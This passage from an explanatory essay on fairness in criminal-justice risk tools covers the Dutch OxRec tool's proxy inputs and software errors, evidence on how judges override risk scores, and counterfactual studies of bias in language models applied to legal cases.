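Refitting makes the predictions right on average in both kinds of neighbourhood, so the objection is correct about accuracy. But 4 of the refitted tool's 9 points for neighbourhood are there only because neighbourhood indicates migration background. Giving everyone the average, the same remedy that kept a phrase on a CV from standing in for an applicant's sex, holds the neighbourhood effect at 5 points. A refitted OxRec could therefore be more accurate and also rely more on proxies. The Inspectorate recommends regular retraining, and the probation service would have to check how each retraining changes the weights for neighbourhood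 and income.

The probation service also dropped an input for severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch data did not record it. The tool therefore scores everyone as if they had no such illness. Since the illness raises the score in the original model, people who have it get scores that are too low.

OxRec still uses sex as an explicit input. In parliamentary answers published by the Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary for justice cites differences between men and women as an example of statistical differences that a tool may be justified in using, if someone substantiates the reasons.

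### The warning about neighbourhood

In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a professor at Maastricht University, warned that the neighbourhood score could bring ethnicity back into the tool, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* reports that he had examined the research behind OxRec and thought courts could use it only if they accepted "wide margins of error". He argued that nobody had ruled out ethnic profiling, though he did not claim to have found it, and that it would be better to stop using the tool for the time being.

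The probation service replied that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted chance by only 0 to 2% on average. The minister responsible said the score selected people by socio-economic status, not by origin, but neither the minister nor the service explained why it could not select by both.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a standard for risk profiling in 2021 and a new version in 2025. It classes both neighbourhood score and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. To use such an input, an organisation must show, among other things, that the input substantially improves the tool and that no reasonable alternative exists. The use must be proportionate, its benefits must outweigh the harm to individuals and society, and the organisation must keep monitoring the tool's quality. Otherwise, the institute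 regards the use as prohibited under the constitution and international treaties.

The Inspectorate concluded that the probation service had not met the conditions. Nobody had compared OxRec with and without the two inputs. The service's defence that an input hardly changes the predictions also counted against it, because such an input is unlikely to improve them substantially. A small average effect can still be harmful, because two percentage points can move a defendant from 49% to 51%, and so from "medium" to "high" risk. The effect of income is unknown.

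The finding is that the probation service had not justified the two inputs. Nobody has measured OxRec's effect by ethnicity, so it is not known whether people with a migration background received higher scores than their later offending warranted. To find out, researchers would have to compare predictions with later offending for people with and without a migration background, then repeat the comparison with the two inputs removed. They would need lawful access to data on origin, and their results would still depend on how evenly the police catch offenders. In the five years after van Dijck's warning, the probation service took no steps to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination by the tool.

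### The programming errors

The programming errors would have occurred whatever inputs the tool used. The probation service's software had swapped OxRec's formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison, which made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for the others. When predicting general reoffending, the software also used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse instead of 0.571, which made the predicted rate for drug users about 6% too low. Both errors had existed since the tool was introduced in 2018.

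In a third error, the software treated people who had been in prison for less than six months as if they had not been in prison, but the swap happened to give them the right formula. Fixing the swap without also fixing this error would make their scores wrong.

To see how much the faults mattered, the Inspectorate scored each of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers twice, once as the developers had intended and once as the Dutch software did, with the two inputs left out.

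| Risk category in the Dutch software | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the category was wrong in about 21% of the combinations, and too low in about two thirds of those cases. Percentages that were too low were off by 4.9 points on average, and those that were too high by 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points.

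The simulation contains no real recommendations and counts each combination of answers once, however rare it is among real defendants. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release about the report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), nevertheless describes wrong assessments in about a quarter of the probation service's recommendations. The swap raised the scores of people who were not in prison, so if they are more common in practice than in the simulation, a larger share of the real errors were too harsh.

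The "intended" score is itself a prediction based on the same Swedish weights, not a record of anyone's behaviour, so the 21% does not include errors caused by those weights or by the changed definitions. The score also appears to count migration background in full. If so, some of the scores listed as too low were low only because the probation service had removed an input that the constitution did not allow it to use.

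### What reached the courts

The Inspectorate did not study how the scores affected the probation service's advice, or how prosecutors and judges weighed that advice. Staff reached the same risk category as OxRec in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024, but this doesn't show whether they followed the tool or would have agreed with it anyway. The training material encouraged them to follow it, and one internal podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

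In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government regrets the errors but argues that it cannot reconstruct their effect, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that nobody can repeat after the fact. Asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier sentence because of such a score, the state secretary answered no, which offers little reassurance when nobody has looked. The probation service could at least recalculate the old scores from the stored answers, if it kept them, and identify the people whose risk category was wrong. This would not show what the judge would have done with the right score, but it would show defendants and their lawyers which cases to re-examine.

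### The developers' reply

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, blamed the flawed predictions on the software's local implementation, which did not involve the original developers. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that Fazel also denied that the algorithm "relies" on older Swedish data.

The first reply is fair about the swapped formulas and the wrong drug weight. The second is harder to accept. The developers tested and recalibrated OxRec on Dutch data, but according to the Inspectorate every weight still came from data on the Swedish prisoners. The developers also supplied the 30.75% figure, so they share responsibility for how the tool handles migration background.

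In its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the probation service defends using a tool in principle, saying that research favours combining a scientific instrument with a professional's judgement over relying on experience alone. The Inspectorate criticises how the probation service used its algorithms. It does not dispute the case for combining the two, and it expressly passes no judgement on the algorithms' scientific quality.

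### Is a weighted sum AI?

The EU AI Act's duties on representative data and human oversight will apply to OxRec if it is an AI system as the Act defines one. The probation service says it is not, because it does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate replies that the Act does not require continued learning. It considers OxRec an AI system because a machine-learning method derived the weights from cases with known outcomes, and a high-risk one because it is meant to estimate the risk that someone will offend. Most of the duties would apply from August 2030, since the tool was already in use. The Inspectorate adds that OxRec would at first sight fall under the Act's ban on predicting crime by profiling, and falls outside the ban only because staff do not base their final estimate solely on the profile.

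Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree that a system need not keep learning to count as AI. They find the argument that OxRec does not use machine learning persuasive at first sight, but not conclusive. People chose OxRec's inputs and how to combine them, and the computer only set the weights, whereas more complex methods also find the combinations. However, some spam filters are just as simple and usually count as machine learning. OxRec's purpose is also to make predictions about individuals, and the Act names predictions as a typical output of AI.

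The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad definition of AI, but they do not bind the courts. Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a broad definition could bring ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act. A narrow definition would exclude scores that can affect a person's liberty, which the Act was partly meant to regulate. They also doubt the Inspectorate's view that three point-based tools for sex offenders are not AI, since these tools also rest on statistical research. A tool that staff fill in on paper would still fall outside the Act, because an AI system must run on a machine. The EU's Court of Justice will have to settle the definition.

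The Dutch constitution and the human rights institute's standard apply to risk profiling whether or not the tool counts as AI. The dispute over whether OxRec is AI therefore matters less than it might seem for defendants who suspect ethnic discrimination.

### Where the repair stands

The probation service learned of the provisional findings in July 2025, repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, Van Bruggen (2026) tells parliament that the service could not pause it earlier because staff needed new working arrangements. Staff have since assessed risk without the tool, and a colleague checks the result. It is unclear whether these assessments are fairer or more accurate than OxRec's.

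The government wants OxRec back in use once the probation service has carried out all the improvements. The service is first to verify the whole software and examine whether using neighbourhood and income as inputs discriminates. It will remove them only if they lead to unjustified distinctions. In mid-February 2026 the Algorithm Register listed the tool as "in development" and said a new Dutch validation was under way. A validation can show again that the Swedish weights fit badly, but only refitting would replace them. The government expected to report to parliament in autumn 2026. No such report seems to have appeared by early December, and it is still unresolved whether the two inputs will stay.

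## Do judges correct a biased score?

It is unclear whether Dutch probation staff followed OxRec or reached the same view on their own. The same doubt applies to every score that a person reads before deciding. A judge might pass on the tool's bias, remove it or add her own.

Critics of risk scores fear automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice even when other information should count against it. They also fear selective override, where a judge sets aside a high score for some defendants but follows the same score for others, so that even a fair tool leads to unfair decisions. Defenders hope judges will consider what the score leaves out, such as Adam Cole's new job.

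### Why the tool's errors don't settle the matter

Suppose a judge jails only people whom the tool flags, and not all of them. Among people who would not reoffend,

share jailed needlessly = false positive rate × share of those flags that the judge follows

| | False positive rate (group A, group B) | Flags the judge follows (A, B) | Jailed needlessly (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal tool, judge always follows it | 40%, 20% | 100%, 100% | 40%, 20% |
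| Unequal tool, judge discounts flags in group A | 40%, 20% | 50%, 100% | 20%, 20% |
| Equal tool, judge overrides selectively | 30%, 30% | 90%, 60% | 27%, 18% |

Even the first row doesn't show that the tool widened the gap between the groups. If the same judge, working alone, would have needlessly jailed 50% of group A and 20% of group B, the tool narrowed it. An audit of a tool's errors, such as ProPublica's count for COMPAS, therefore can't show how many more Black defendants went to jail because of the tool. That requires comparing decisions made with the score to decisions made without it.

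### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of this kind, which ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for people due at a first hearing after arrest. The judge received a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group, because only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew what they would be. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's work and family.

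The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which means release on a written promise to return. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives these counts:

| Recommendation and decision | Judge without the printout | Judge with the printout |
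|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

In these counts, the judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases when she had not seen the printout of its recommendation and in 75.5% when she had. Only the extra 5.6 percentage points can be an effect of the printout. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate at which judges with the printout followed it. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the printout, so the printout slightly changed which defendants got cash bail but hardly changed how many.

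To find out whether the changes were improvements, the researchers faced the same problem of missing outcomes as the New York bail study. Randomisation solves it for the comparison between the two groups, because both contain about the same share of people who would have no new arrest if released on a signature bond. The judge either releases such a person on a signature bond, which the records show, or needlessly imposes cash bail. If the share of people released on a signature bond with no new arrest is one point higher in one group than in the other, the share needlessly given cash bail must be about one point lower.

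In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, the judge decided 943 people's cases without the printout, and 494 of them (52.4%) got a signature bond and had no new arrest. When she had the printout, 503 of 948 people (53.1%) did, so needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. The share of people who got a signature bond and did have a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

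Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the defendants and also found no significant change in either kind of error, overall, by race or by sex. The trial could easily have missed a change of three or four percentage points, and its results for small groups are less certain. The judge imposed cash bail on 17 of 81 non-white women without the printout and 6 of 73 with it, while the rate for white women was 21% in both cases. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky, but with so few women this may be chance.

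The tool alone would have been harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following it every time would have led to more needless cash bail. The difference was clear for non-white defendants, so the judge's discretion protected them from some of the tool's errors. She could have done this just by being more lenient, without recognising which recommendations were wrong. The researchers found no evidence that the printout made her better at recognising them.

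Whether the judge alone was better than the tool alone depends on how one weighs their errors. The trial data favour the judge if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. The criminal justice agencies that Chouldechova cites consider such a release worse than needless bail, and with their weights the data favour neither the judge nor the tool.

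All these figures come from interim data. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the trial's final report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, and a court considering the PSA should also consult that report.

### Who gets the benefit of an override

The evidence that judges override scores selectively is stronger in Virginia, where courts began using a risk score for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. People with low scores were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just either side of the cut-off, who were almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, so the score influenced judges. But fewer than half of all the people recommended for an alternative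 got one.

Judges' overrides varied with the defendant's age and race. Among defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23. Among defendants with high scores, they were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white ones, but there was no significant racial difference among those with low scores. Leniency towards the young need not be a mistake, because youth can reduce blame even though it raises the risk of reoffending, and a sentence may reflect both. It is hard to think of a similar reason for the racial difference, although the judges may have known things about these cases that the researchers did not.

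Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in the racial gap in sentences after the tool was introduced, though their data could not rule out a moderate increase. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the score, Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to white defendants'. Black defendants had higher scores on average and were also less likely to benefit from an override. Stevenson and Doleac treat the 17% figure as a warning sign rather than a general estimate, since these judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

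The tool's influence also faded after the first two years. The share of low-risk defendants who got an alternative to jail or prison later fell from 45–50% to 35–40%. One Virginia judge said of risk scores, "I also don't go to psychics". In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

### Judges who override well

Some judges do make up for what a score lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, the researchers estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Using the same release rate separates a judge's skill from her strictness.

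On average, the judges' overrides raised missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden the tool at random. The 10% who beat the tool were both more accurate and fairer. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for people who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have done better because of how they used information that the tool did not have.

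The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the sample had only 62 judges, so these contrasts depend on about six people and should not guide recruitment.

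These results can be reconciled with the Dane County trial, where the tool alone was no better than the judge and wrongly burdened more people. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas the PSA recommended cash bail more often than the Dane County judge imposed it. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still cause more needless detention if its threshold is too low.

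### When the score provides cover

A score can also influence a judge by changing what she risks if she is lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges got an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even where the predicted risk stayed the same.

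Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, but sentences for rape became about 24% shorter after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from public anger if the person reoffended. Elections can instead make judges more cautious. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, while missed hearings and new arrests changed little. If one group gets more recommendations to detain, more of these extra detentions will fall on its members.

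### How far the reviews can be trusted

In laboratory experiments, people also use scores imperfectly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which a score made participants' predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone. The score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effects differed by race among high-risk defendants. Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment with practising judges in which risk information widened the gap between sentences for richer and poorer defendants.

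Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two reviews of studies of tools in actual use. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 studies and found that tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37% and of reoffending by 15%. If 40% of people would otherwise have been locked up, the first reduction would bring that figure down to about 30%, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small. Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Many studies of this kind compare a court before and after it adopts a tool, but a court that adopts one as part of a bail reform might jail fewer people even without the tool. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but they also found few good studies.

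Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The frequent overrides and the fading influence in Virginia support them. Their conclusion about the size of the effects is convincing for American risk tools, but the one about over-reliance is less secure, because a judge could override many correct scores and still defer to the wrong ones. Testing this directly would mean giving judges some scores that are wrong on purpose, which none of the court studies did.

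### From a score to a draft

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out research on AI that writes legal documents, so their findings may not apply to those tools. A judge can compare a score, which is a single number, with her own impression of the defendant, whereas a draft decision gives her the facts and reasons already in order. The draft is meant to save her from reading the file, but if it omits something like the hospital letter in Cole's case, she can find the omission only by reading the file.

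Judges also have more reason to keep using drafts than scores. Judges in Virginia may have lost interest in the score because it did little for them, but a draft saves time even when it is wrong. A judge who rejects a draft must write a replacement, which takes longer than the sentence needed to reject a score. Participants in the hiring experiment mostly went along with an AI's biases unless these were obvious, and a well-written draft can make bias hard to see. However, they were not judges and did not have to give reasons that an appeal court might read.

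There is very little direct evidence on judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, which did influence the judges. A draft from such a model might make a judge more consistent, or she might rewrite it only for defendants she likes. The experiment can't show which, because none of the judges used the model. No experiment seems to have measured whether a biased draft leads judges to make biased decisions.

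### A trial for a tribunal

An immigration tribunal could start with closed files, where a mistake would harm nobody. Each judge would get the full file, either alone, with an accurate AI summary, or with an AI summary from which researchers had removed a fact that helps the applicant, such as a medical report. In half of the copies, the applicant would have a different nationality but an equally strong claim. As in their normal work, the judges would know that summaries can contain errors, and they would have no more time than usual.

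If judges refuse more claims when the summary is defective than when it is accurate, they are relying on it too much. If refusals rise more for one nationality than for others, judges are correcting the summary selectively. Comparing decisions made with an accurate summary to those made without one would show whether even an accurate summary changes decisions.

The tribunal would need about 770 decisions, split equally between accurate and defective summaries, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 50% to 60%. It would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting that the rise is ten points larger for one nationality than for another, and more if the same few judges decide many of the cases. Several tribunals would probably have to pool their judges.

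If the judges caught most of the omissions, the tribunal could run a second trial on live cases with ordinary summaries. The last digit of the case number would determine which cases get a summary, as in Dane County. The tribunal would compare refusals by nationality with and without a summary, and other judges would decide a sample of the cases again from the full file, without seeing the summary or the first decision. The trial should last several years, because judges may check summaries less carefully once they are used to them.

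## Do language models treat like cases alike?

A trial of this kind would show whether judges catch bias in an AI summary. How much bias the summary contains depends on the language model, and on whether its output changes when two people's cases differ only in a legally irrelevant detail.

Adam Cole's point sheet uses only his five answers, so it has to treat him the same as anyone else who gave those answers. A language model that reads his whole file has no fixed list of inputs that someone could inspect. His name, the grammar of his statement and the court's letterhead are all part of the text, and any of them can act as a proxy. The model has also learned from news, fiction and online arguments, as well as from any judgments in its training data, so it can associate a dialect with crime even if no judge has made that association.

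### Changing one detail in a file

Researchers use counterfactual tests, which compare a language model's outputs for case files that differ in only one trait, because how the model treats women or migrants can't be read from its weights. Suppose a tribunal runs 1,000 files through a model twice, once with a male applicant and once with a female one, and the recommendation changes in 150 of them. If 75 changes favour the women and 75 favour the men, the model is inconsistent but not biased on average. If 110 favour the women and 40 the men, the rate of favourable recommendations is 7 percentage points higher for women.

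Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the applicant's sex, because a model can give different answers to the same question. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) estimated this noise by changing only punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of decisions changed. A test that doesn't account for this noise can exaggerate the effect of a trait.

The trait must also be legally irrelevant. A defendant's occupation doesn't matter in most theft cases, but it does in a bribery case. The test doesn't measure whether the decisions are right, so a model that refused every asylum claim would pass.

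### Chinese criminal judgments

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, applied the test to 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They defined 65 traits with 161 possible values in total and made a version of each judgment for each value, which gave a collection of 177,100 case files called JudiFair. Some traits describe the defendant or the victim, such as sex, ethnicity or wealth. Others describe the procedure, such as the judge's age, the level of the court or whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each trait, the researchers left out crimes where it could matter legally. They tested 16 models, 15 of them in the main run, which used the least random setting.

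On average, the models' output changed with the trait in over 15% of judgments. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that models can give different answers to identical prompts, so some of these changes may be noise.

To find out whether a trait consistently pushed sentences up or down, the researchers used a regression to compare versions of the same judgment. They tested 96 trait values for each model. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5 of the 96 would look significant by chance, so the researchers calculated how likely each model was to get a total at least as high as its own by chance. A total of ten or more, for example, would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. By this standard, 14 of the 15 models were biased. The calculation assumes that the 96 tests are independent, but they may not be, since they draw on the same collection of judgments.

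When the defendant's sex or household registration made a difference, models generally gave women shorter sentences and tended to give people registered in the countryside longer ones. Earlier studies had found both patterns among human judges. But the models also responded to traits that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation, so they probably learned some of their biases elsewhere.

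Court level was among the traits with the most bias. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may learn to associate them with long sentences. This association helps it predict what a real court did, but a court's level does not justify a longer sentence for the same crime.

Models whose sentences were closer to judges' actual sentences were biased on more traits. Hu and colleagues infer that a model that learns judges' decisions well also learns their biases. Another possible explanation is that a small, steady bias is hard to detect in a model that answers erratically, so the less accurate models may be no fairer. The more inconsistent models did show fewer statistically significant biases.

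Newer and larger models did no better than older and smaller ones. However, most of the models tested were small or mid-sized and did not use extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. One reasoning model, from DeepSeek, showed no clear improvement. The sentences the models proposed differed from the real ones by more than five years on average and were generally harsher. The study is good evidence that irrelevant details affected many models of its time, but it covers one legal system and provides little evidence of the size of the effect in a current model that a court might use.

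### Dialect

Dialect affects the wording of a person's whole statement, unlike a name or a court, which can be changed in a few words. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, asked models to convict or acquit someone of an unspecified crime. The only evidence was a text in either African American English or standard American English. According to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In an imaginary murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others.

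No court would decide a case on such evidence, and the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old. But a retest found that later models still judged the dialect negatively. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 short texts in both dialects, keeping the content the same, and asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, yes-or-no questions about them.

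| Question | Change in "yes" answers for African American English (percentage points) | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

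The first result is the least surprising, since many people would also call standard English more professional. The results on intelligence and anger are more worrying for courts, because grammar is not evidence of either. Törnberg did not ask for verdicts, so we can't tell from the retest whether the gap in convictions remains.

When Törnberg changed only the names, the gaps were much smaller. With Black names, models called about 1 percentage point more of the texts aggressive, but also rated the person as slightly more hireable. Törnberg suspects developers have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest to audit. A court that tested a model only by swapping names would miss the effect of dialect.

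The bias can also depend on how the model is prompted. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. The models rated African American English worse on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap grew when they saw both versions together, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. Kondapally and colleagues also cite research that found a similar bias in German, where models judged speakers of some dialects more negatively than speakers of standard German.

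Under-representation in training data is part of the explanation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research showing that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because developers' data-cleaning filters remove it disproportionately often. This scarcity can explain why models misinterpret the dialect, but it doesn't fully explain why they associate it with anger or low intelligence. They probably learned those associations from prejudice in their training text.

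### Later tests in legal settings

Names seem to affect later models less. Basu and Chakraborty tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on invented decisions in ten fields. In criminal justice, changes such as replacing "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington" altered 3.7% of decisions, which random variation could explain, but there were only about ten cases per model. On 200 cases based on ProPublica's Broward County data, GPT-5.2 changed 7.5% of its decisions. The margin of error ran from 4.6% to 12%, so random variation could explain that result too. GPT-5.2 changed 16% of its decisions when the same facts were framed in terms of rehabilitation instead of reoffending, though there were only 50 such cases.

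*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models with published results for people. The models rated a student as more moral after a classmate had broken her iPad, although being a victim is not evidence of good character. Their ratings rose by between 0.5 and 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 for people. But prestige generally influenced the models less than it influenced people. When an expert witness came from Yale rather than Ohio State, the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was changed by at most 0.6 points out of ten, compared with 1.5 for people.

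The study used few cases and ran each only ten times, but it also found wide variation that averages hide. In a discrimination claim against an employer, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. A model that is unbiased on average is of little use to a claimant if the award depends so heavily on chance.

Family law provides some evidence on whether models treat men and women alike. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, described a Czech divorce to four models and asked how the parents should share the children's time. In each version, one parent had a problem such as heavy drinking. When that parent had repeatedly hurt the other, GPT-5 nano gave him an average of 2% of the children's time if he was a father called Adam, and gave her 22% if she was a mother called Eve. When the labels "Parent1" and "Parent2" replaced the names, the same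 two parents got 15% and 5%. Using the names therefore lowered the father's share by 13 percentage points and raised the mother's by 17.

Each of these averages comes from about 20 answers that varied widely, and the names did not always lower the father's share. When he drank heavily, the name Adam raised it from 19% to 28%. Harašta and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and note that the neutral version may still have revealed the parents' sex, because it specified which parent had taken parental leave.

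In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors with different backgrounds and politics in 500 invented American criminal cases. They included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are among the newest models in any legal test. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose background was the opposite of their own. This shows that models can imitate a partisan juror when prompted to, but not how they judge without an assigned role. Adding an emotional statement from the defendant left most verdicts unchanged, but made them slightly harsher on average in 15 of the 20 models.

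Developers have released stronger language models since these tests on legal cases, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the newer models. It would be unsafe to assume that they have the same biases as the earlier models or that they have lost them. In tests on CVs, the gap between Black and white names reversed from one generation of models to the next.

### The same case for models and judges

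The results most favourable to language models come from experiments in which sitting judges decided the same case. In the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs when precedent supported it and the defendant regretted the violence and had later worked for reconciliation. Only about 40% of the judges did the same. When the defendant was unrepentant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 24 of 25 runs, and all the judges upheld it. Only 31 judges took part, spread over four versions of the case, so their percentages are rough.

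None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons. The judges had only an hour, and three of them wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, a mistake GPT-4o never made.

Posner and Saran repeated the test on other models. Gemini 3 Pro also followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect, but Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest documents. Posner and Saran suspect that these summaries left out the sympathetic details, but this is doubtful because the details were only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

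*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger injured in a car crash was owed $750,000 for pain and suffering, and the judge had to choose between Nebraska law, which allowed the full amount, and Kansas law, which capped it at $250,000. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, little better than chance, and some older models did slightly worse. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. In some versions of the case, the law required judges to find the state with the closest connection to it, so some of the judges' apparent errors may have been a legitimate use of discretion.

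GPT-4o and law students who had taken part in the same experiment were better than the judges at treating like cases alike, at least if the defendant's later remorse had no bearing on his guilt. Posner and Saran don't conclude that the models are better judges. They point out that GPT-4o decided much like the students, and few people would prefer students to professional judges. Judges who depart from a rule can also prevent an unjust result. Both points are reasons to doubt that judging is only a matter of following rules.

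*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also found that people disagreed much more than models did, even when the models came from different families and were given different prompts. Agreement between models benefits the parties only if the shared answer is fair. All 19 models in Törnberg's test rated speakers of African American English as less educated, so a court could not have avoided that bias by switching between them.

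Both experiments with judges varied facts stated explicitly in the text, such as remorse or a job as a drug dealer, but did not vary race or dialect. A model may disregard an easily identified irrelevant fact and still respond to a person's grammar.

### What reduces the bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. In tests by Kondapally and colleagues, such instructions reduced dialect bias in most cases, but the effect varied with the wording and between runs. In hiring tests, instructions not to discriminate failed once the prompts contained realistic details. An instruction can also change the model's stated reasons without changing its decision. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide like a legal realist, someone who weighs practical and moral consequences, it wrote about consequences but still upheld every conviction.

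Hiding identities works better, though not perfectly. California requires prosecutors to make a first decision on charges from a police report without names, races or descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested their own program, which uses a language model to remove these details. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In their test, only 3.3% of reports still contained something the law requires prosecutors to hide. An earlier version made far more mistakes, partly because it missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man.

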